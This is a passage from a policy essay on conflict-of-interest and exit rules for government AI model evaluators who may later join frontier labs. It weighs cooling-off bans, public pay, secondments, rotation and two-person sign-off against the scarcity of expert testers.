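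Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency until February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reported. The agency's director had no formal role in testing AI models then, but now decides which models qualify for testing. If a director made the same move today, four months after leaving, it would raise a much more serious question about conflicts of interest.

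### AISI and the EU AI Office

Departures from the two European bodies are harder to trace. Britain and the EU publish information about officials' new jobs mostly for senior staff, so an ordinary tester who left for a lab would probably not appear. The shortage of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many people have moved.

Both bodies could easily fix this by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and what kind of employer they join. AISI is large enough to give totals without naming anyone. If 12 of 20 departing staff joined frontier labs in a year, Parliament would have good reason to ask about the last tests they worked on, but if only two did, movement to the labs would be a smaller problem than many critics fear.

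### What would count as favour

None of these moves is evidence of favouritism by itself, even when the official joined the company soon after leaving government. Better evidence would be a decision that treated the future employer more favourably than its rivals, without a good technical reason, when the official could expect a job there. A tester might make fewer attempts to break that company's model, or describe a weakness in it more mildly than the same weakness in a rival's. A procurement official might award the company a contract without competition or approve an inflated price, as Darleen Druyun did for Boeing.

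Policy decisions are the hardest to judge because a rule usually helps several companies, and officials often believe in the policies they write. A clause that exempted only one lab would be suspicious. Emails showing that the official who wrote it was discussing a job with that lab the same week would be much stronger evidence.

Nothing published about the moves described here seems to meet this standard. In its newsletter, the Revolving Door Project explains what companies could gain from former officials' knowledge and contacts, but it doesn't identify any decision that an official changed for a future employer.

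The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and his recruits had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. The allegation concerns ties that officials brought with them, not jobs they hoped to get. It also doesn't distinguish loyalty to an investor from sincere agreement about AI risk, which was common among people working on the subject. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before Anthropic had released a model to the public.

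The lack of proven favouritism is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see the records that would reveal it. They don't know when most of these officials first discussed a job, and CAISI publishes too little for anyone to compare its treatment of different American labs. In Christiano's case, the most important question is whether he was still working on OpenAI's models after his first talks with the company. The Commerce Department's inspector general could settle it by comparing the dates.

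## How strict the rules should be when experts are scarce

Banning government evaluators from later joining frontier labs gives them less reason to please a lab while in government, so their decisions are less likely to be biased or to be suspected of bias. But a ban also makes the government job less attractive to anyone who might want to work at a lab later, which includes most of the people who can test a frontier model.

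An exit rule that is too strict or too lax could hurt AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, credits voluntary cooperation and access to talent for what the institute has achieved so far. A strict rule puts access to talent at risk, while a lax one may make labs less willing to cooperate, because a lab that shows AISI an unreleased model doesn't want the tester to join a competitor a month later.

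Lax rules can also damage a body's standing even when nobody has made a biased decision. In 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep his post at the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that this was a clear conflict of interest. She didn't accuse Clifford of favouring Anthropic, but she asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. ARIA doesn't test AI models. The same arrangement would presumably do more damage at AISI, which does.

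### The pay gap and how long people stay

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, offers salaries from £65,000 at the lowest level to £145,000 at the highest. The New York Times reports that only senior leaders can earn more. At the top level, almost half the salary is a "technical allowance" that doesn't count towards the pension. The employer therefore contributes 28.97 per cent of base pay alone, about £21,600 a year, instead of the £42,000 it would contribute on the full salary.

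This pay scale seems to have stayed the same despite inflation. An advert from before 2025, when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute, offered £105,000 to £135,000 for two levels that had the same range in September 2026.

Pay figures for the labs are rougher, partly because much of the pay comes in shares. Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer is about five times AISI's top technical salary of roughly $195,000. The American centre is similarly constrained, since basic pay for career executives in the federal government is capped at $228,000 and pay for most other federal staff at just under $200,000.

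On these figures, an engineer who spends two years at AISI's top technical level instead of at a lab gives up about $1.6 million before tax. If a rule then keeps her out of the labs for another year, and she spends it at a university earning $200,000, she gives up a further $800,000, which raises the cost of her public service by half. If she had stayed at AISI for ten years, the same rule would have raised that cost by only a tenth. An exit ban therefore adds the most, proportionally, to the cost of a short "tour of duty", and AISI relies on people who come for one.

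The arithmetic probably overstates how many people a ban would deter, because anyone who turned down a multimillion-dollar offer in order to work at AISI cares about something besides money. But journalists interview the people who took the job. Those who looked at the terms and stayed at a lab are much harder to find, so it is hard to tell how many were deterred.

There is little public evidence on how long evaluators stay. In another advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for recruits who can stay at least 24 months, and its advert from before the renaming offered terms of 12 to 24 months. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, showed no open technical roles at one point in 2026, perhaps because the institute had everyone it wanted or was between recruitment rounds. Neither AISI nor the American centre appears to publish a vacancy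 rate.

The best-documented departure is that of Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who left after about two years, but not for a lab's money. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the job his favourite to date and says he is leaving for family reasons, to return to California and start a nonprofit. By October he was chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) inquiry.

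Irving's account also suggests that a government can attract experts with research opportunities instead of salary. He had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, but found far more room for independent research outside the labs than he had thought. He isn't a neutral witness, because he still advises AISI and wants to recruit for it. But the freedom to publish is a real attraction, and so is access to several companies' unreleased models, which a lab can't match.

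### The choices inside an exit rule

The length of a cooling-off period is one of several choices and may not be the most important, though people often argue about whether it should be one year or two.

The first question is whom the rules should cover. American law uses a pay threshold, and British rules depend heavily on grade. Neither fits AI testing well, because a junior tester may have seen more of a lab's secrets than her director has. The New York Times described an AISI red team whose leader was 25. A rule could instead cover anyone who had seen an unreleased model or a confidential result in the past year, and exclude staff who had not, such as press officers.

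A rule could also restrict moves to only the labs a person has assessed, to all frontier labs, or to the whole AI industry. The broadest version would restrict moves like Irving's, which gave no lab an obvious advantage. The narrowest would not cover a job at a consultancy that works mainly for one of the assessed labs, unless the rule also covered work done on a lab's behalf.

The rules could let a former evaluator work at a lab but forbid her from taking part in anything related to her old employer's tests, including by giving private advice. Labs have plenty of work that never involves the government, so this would restrict her much less than a ban on the job. Compliance is hard to check, though, because nobody outside the lab hears what she says to colleagues in private.

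AISI and the American centre could reduce this difficulty without a new law by adding a clause to their existing testing agreements with the labs. Each lab would promise to keep former evaluators out of its dealings with the testers and to record what those people worked on. A lab has some reason to sign, since the same clause would protect its secrets when an evaluator joined a rival.

How long the rule should last depends on its purpose. If the aim is to protect secrets about unreleased models, six months or a year may be enough, because by then the models have usually been released or are out of date. A rule meant to reduce the temptation to please a future employer needs to last longer, because a short wait barely changes what a lab job is worth. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel suggests that regulators wait at least two years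 before joining companies they used to oversee. An evaluator who worked at AISI for the requested 24 months would then be barred from those companies for at least as long as she had served.

Someone also has to be able to grant exceptions, because no rule will fit every case. An official's own managers know the most about her work, but they may want to reward a popular colleague or stay on good terms with an AI lab. An outside commission would be more independent but slower. Whoever decides, publishing each exception with a reason would take little effort. Colleagues in a small team could guess whom an unnamed notice concerned, but people who take jobs at well-known companies can't expect much secrecy about the move.

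### What each remedy solves

Exit rules mostly make it harder to recruit people, but some of the other ways to deal with the problem make it easier.

| Measure | What it helps with | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contacts only | Lobbying of former colleagues | Allows private advice and leaves the hope of a job |
| Ban on joining a lab she has assessed | Favouring that lab | Closes most labs to someone who tests them all |
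| Paid cooling-off period | Leaks of fresh secrets, and lost income | Pays people not to work, at far less than a lab would |
| Higher public pay | Recruitment, and the pull of a lab job | Expensive, and hard to justify to other officials |
| Secondment with recusal | An immediate shortage of skill | A person on loan from a lab can test few models |
| In-house training | Dependence on industry for staff | Slow, and labs can hire the people it produces |
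| Rotation between labs | Growing too close to one company | Loses detailed knowledge of that company's models |
| Two-person sign-off | Leniency by one tester | Uses more staff time |

A paid cooling-off period is the most obvious compromise, because the government gets its delay and the evaluator keeps a salary. The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, offers a precedent. It can pay an allowance to former staff who are out of work because of a waiting period.

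AISI could afford these payments. If ten people left for labs each year, giving each six months' pay on a £120,000 salary would cost £600,000, just under 1 per cent of the institute's £66 million budget. Doing the same for three people leaving the American centre on $190,000 salaries would cost $285,000, nearly 3 per cent of its $10 million budget. But the payments replace only the government salary, so someone with a $1 million offer would still lose about $400,000 over the six months. The scheme would therefore only partly reduce the deterrent.

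A long notice period might achieve some of the same things with less burden. Von Knebel mentions evidence that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. An oversight body could ask for three months' notice and move the departing official to work that doesn't affect any lab, such as training new staff. This would not address the first nine months of that final year.

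Higher pay helps with both recruitment and bias, since an evaluator who is content to stay has less reason to please other potential employers. AISI can't afford to match the labs' pay. Even if all of its 100 or so technical staff already earned £145,000, raising them to $1 million each would cost about £60 million a year, nearly doubling its budget. An extra £30,000 each would cost £3 million before pensions and leave most of the pay gap, but it might keep an evaluator for a third year.

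Congress made such an exception in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, when it let the federal bank regulators set their pay outside the ordinary government scale. Banks cover much of the cost through compulsory fees. The American AI centre would need new money as well as permission to do the same, because its appropriation from Congress is small.

Secondments bring in skilled people at once, without requiring them to give up their careers. Von Knebel points to Singapore, which both sends civil servants to companies and takes people from them, and to a Canadian exchange programme that aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service. But someone on loan from an AI lab would have to recuse herself from testing its models and its competitors', which would leave her almost nothing to test. She could still help build testing software. Nguyen and colleagues suggest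 a similar role for company engineers, who would work on shared tools when the new body started.

A person on loan also takes her knowledge with her when she leaves. Von Knebel warns that temporary expertise can leave a regulator more dependent on industry than before, and recommends that secondments have explicit goals for what permanent staff should learn. For AISI, that might mean a written test method that the team could run without her.

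The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long rotated the inspectors it stations at power plants, moving them after at most seven years. These inspectors work beside the operator's staff every day, and rotation limits the friendships and shared outlook that Kwak worries about. It works partly because the United States has more than fifty nuclear plant sites, so an inspector always has somewhere else to go.

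If there are five labs, rotating evaluators among them conflicts with banning evaluators from joining labs they have assessed. An evaluator who changed labs every six months would have assessed four of the five after two years, so she could join only the fifth. If she had assessed a single lab for the whole two years, she could join any of the other four, but she would have had much longer to grow fond of the people there. An oversight body that wants both protections should probably rotate people about once a year and apply the ban only to the labs a person assessed most recently.

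Two-person sign-off avoids this conflict because it doesn't restrict anyone's career. Two evaluators, ideally with no former employer in common, would have to agree on when to stop testing and what to leave out of the report. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of going easy on a lab, both would do so in one test in a hundred. The chances aren't fully independent, though, since both may hope to work at the same place. The second evaluator must repeat some of the work, because a busy colleague who only reads the report is likely to approve it, as supervisors at the patent office mostly do. This would add modestly to AISI's workload, but it could noticeably reduce the number of models that a centre as small as the American one can test.

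### Training evaluators and giving them a career

Von Knebel argues more broadly that regulators should build their own expertise and treat any borrowed expertise as a supplement. The brief recommends comparing salaries with the private sector, paying for independent technical assessments, training staff as a whole, and using several channels of outside advice so that none becomes dominant. It cites AISI as a model of internal capacity. The recommendations are sensible, but the list is long for a body with a small budget, and the brief doesn't rank them or estimate their cost.

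The brief recommends a two-year cooling-off period, though it accepts that such periods may put off talented applicants by narrowing their later careers, and notes research in which companies preferred to hire tougher regulators. Two years may be right if pay rises at the same time, but a government could easily adopt the ban, which is free, and postpone the pay rise.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission trains inspectors at its own centre in Tennessee, on full-size simulators of reactor control rooms. Many of its staff learned about reactors in the Navy, not at a power company. AISI gives its staff a stipend and five days a year for learning, which is generous for an office job but won't turn a good programmer into an expert on frontier models. The harder problem is that no government trains its own frontier models, so AI has no equivalent of the Navy as a source of experts. Published models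 can fill some of this gap, because trainees can study their inner workings without a company's permission.

Nguyen and colleagues want to go further and make evaluation "a profession rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". They propose stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules, and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards. The United States already offers such scholarships in cybersecurity, and graduates owe roughly as many years of service as the scholarship lasted.

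A scholarship reaches people before a lab has hired them, and it keeps them in the job at first without restricting what they do later. Its weakness is that the penalty for leaving early is usually repayment. A graduate who owed $100,000 might hesitate to leave, but a lab that wanted her could easily pay the debt.

A profession of AI evaluators would also make a strict exit ban less of a burden, so the ban would deter fewer people from oversight work. At present, an evaluator who can't join a lab has few other places to use her skills. If there were several government testing bodies, nonprofits such as METR and perhaps licensed verifiers, she could change jobs without joining a company she had tested.

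Rules can also place some of the burden on organisations instead of individuals, as they do in auditing. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. A similar rule for private AI verifiers could require a lab to change verifiers if it hired the head of the team that assessed it. The rule would suit AISI much less well, because a government body can't stop testing a lab's models just because the lab hired one of its officials.

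None of this will be ready soon. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that other assurance professions took decades to develop, usually in response to market failures and crises. Financial auditing took much of its shape after the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and Congress was still reforming it in 2002. Nguyen and colleagues give no timetable or budget for their proposal. Evaluators who leave AISI in 2027 will be subject to whatever exit rules exist by then.

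### A strict ban or a light one

One argument for a strict ban is that, with so few frontier labs, an evaluator may test every company she would like to join. Another is that a mistake about a biological weapon could do far more harm than a few unfilled posts. A strict ban also means that nobody has to judge the evaluator's motives or trust her managers to be tough with a friend.

An oversight body can fail through lack of skill as well as through bias. Suppose a team would find 80 per cent of dangerous flaws but play down one in twenty of those it found, in the hope of future jobs at AI companies. It would report 76 per cent of the flaws. If a ban on taking such jobs removed all the bias but put off so many good people that the team found only 70 per cent, the public would be less safe. If the team still found 78 per cent, the ban would be worth having. Von Knebel adds that understaffed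 regulators rely more on companies for information, so a ban that leaves a regulator short of staff could increase industry's influence.

Nobody has measured either quantity for AI testers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicted that a ban on contacts would have only small effects on recruitment, but such a ban burdens an engineer very little. Their prediction therefore doesn't show how many engineers would refuse a job that kept them out of the labs.

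Supporters of light rules can point out that labs need people who find flaws, and that a former evaluator may improve the lab's own testing. On this view, banning former officials from lobbying their old colleagues and requiring officials to step aside once job talks begin deals with the clearest abuses. Stricter rules would drive away experts for the sake of appearances.

This argument gives too little weight to what a lab gains from a former evaluator who does no lobbying. She may be most useful for telling her new colleagues which attacks the government tries first, and a ban on contacts wouldn't prevent that. Labs' demand for skilled people also doesn't rule out bias towards a particular lab, as the patent examiners showed.

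Which side has the better argument depends on the official's seniority. For an ordinary evaluator, the case for light rules seems stronger, provided that a second person checks her work and the lab that hires her keeps her out of its dealings with the testers for a year. That case is weaker for the head of the body, because she decides what to publish, knows every lab's results, and may be wanted by a company more for her influence than for her engineering. A year's paid ban on joining any frontier lab would put off some candidates for that job, but the government would have to recruit only one director at a time and pay for only one ban.
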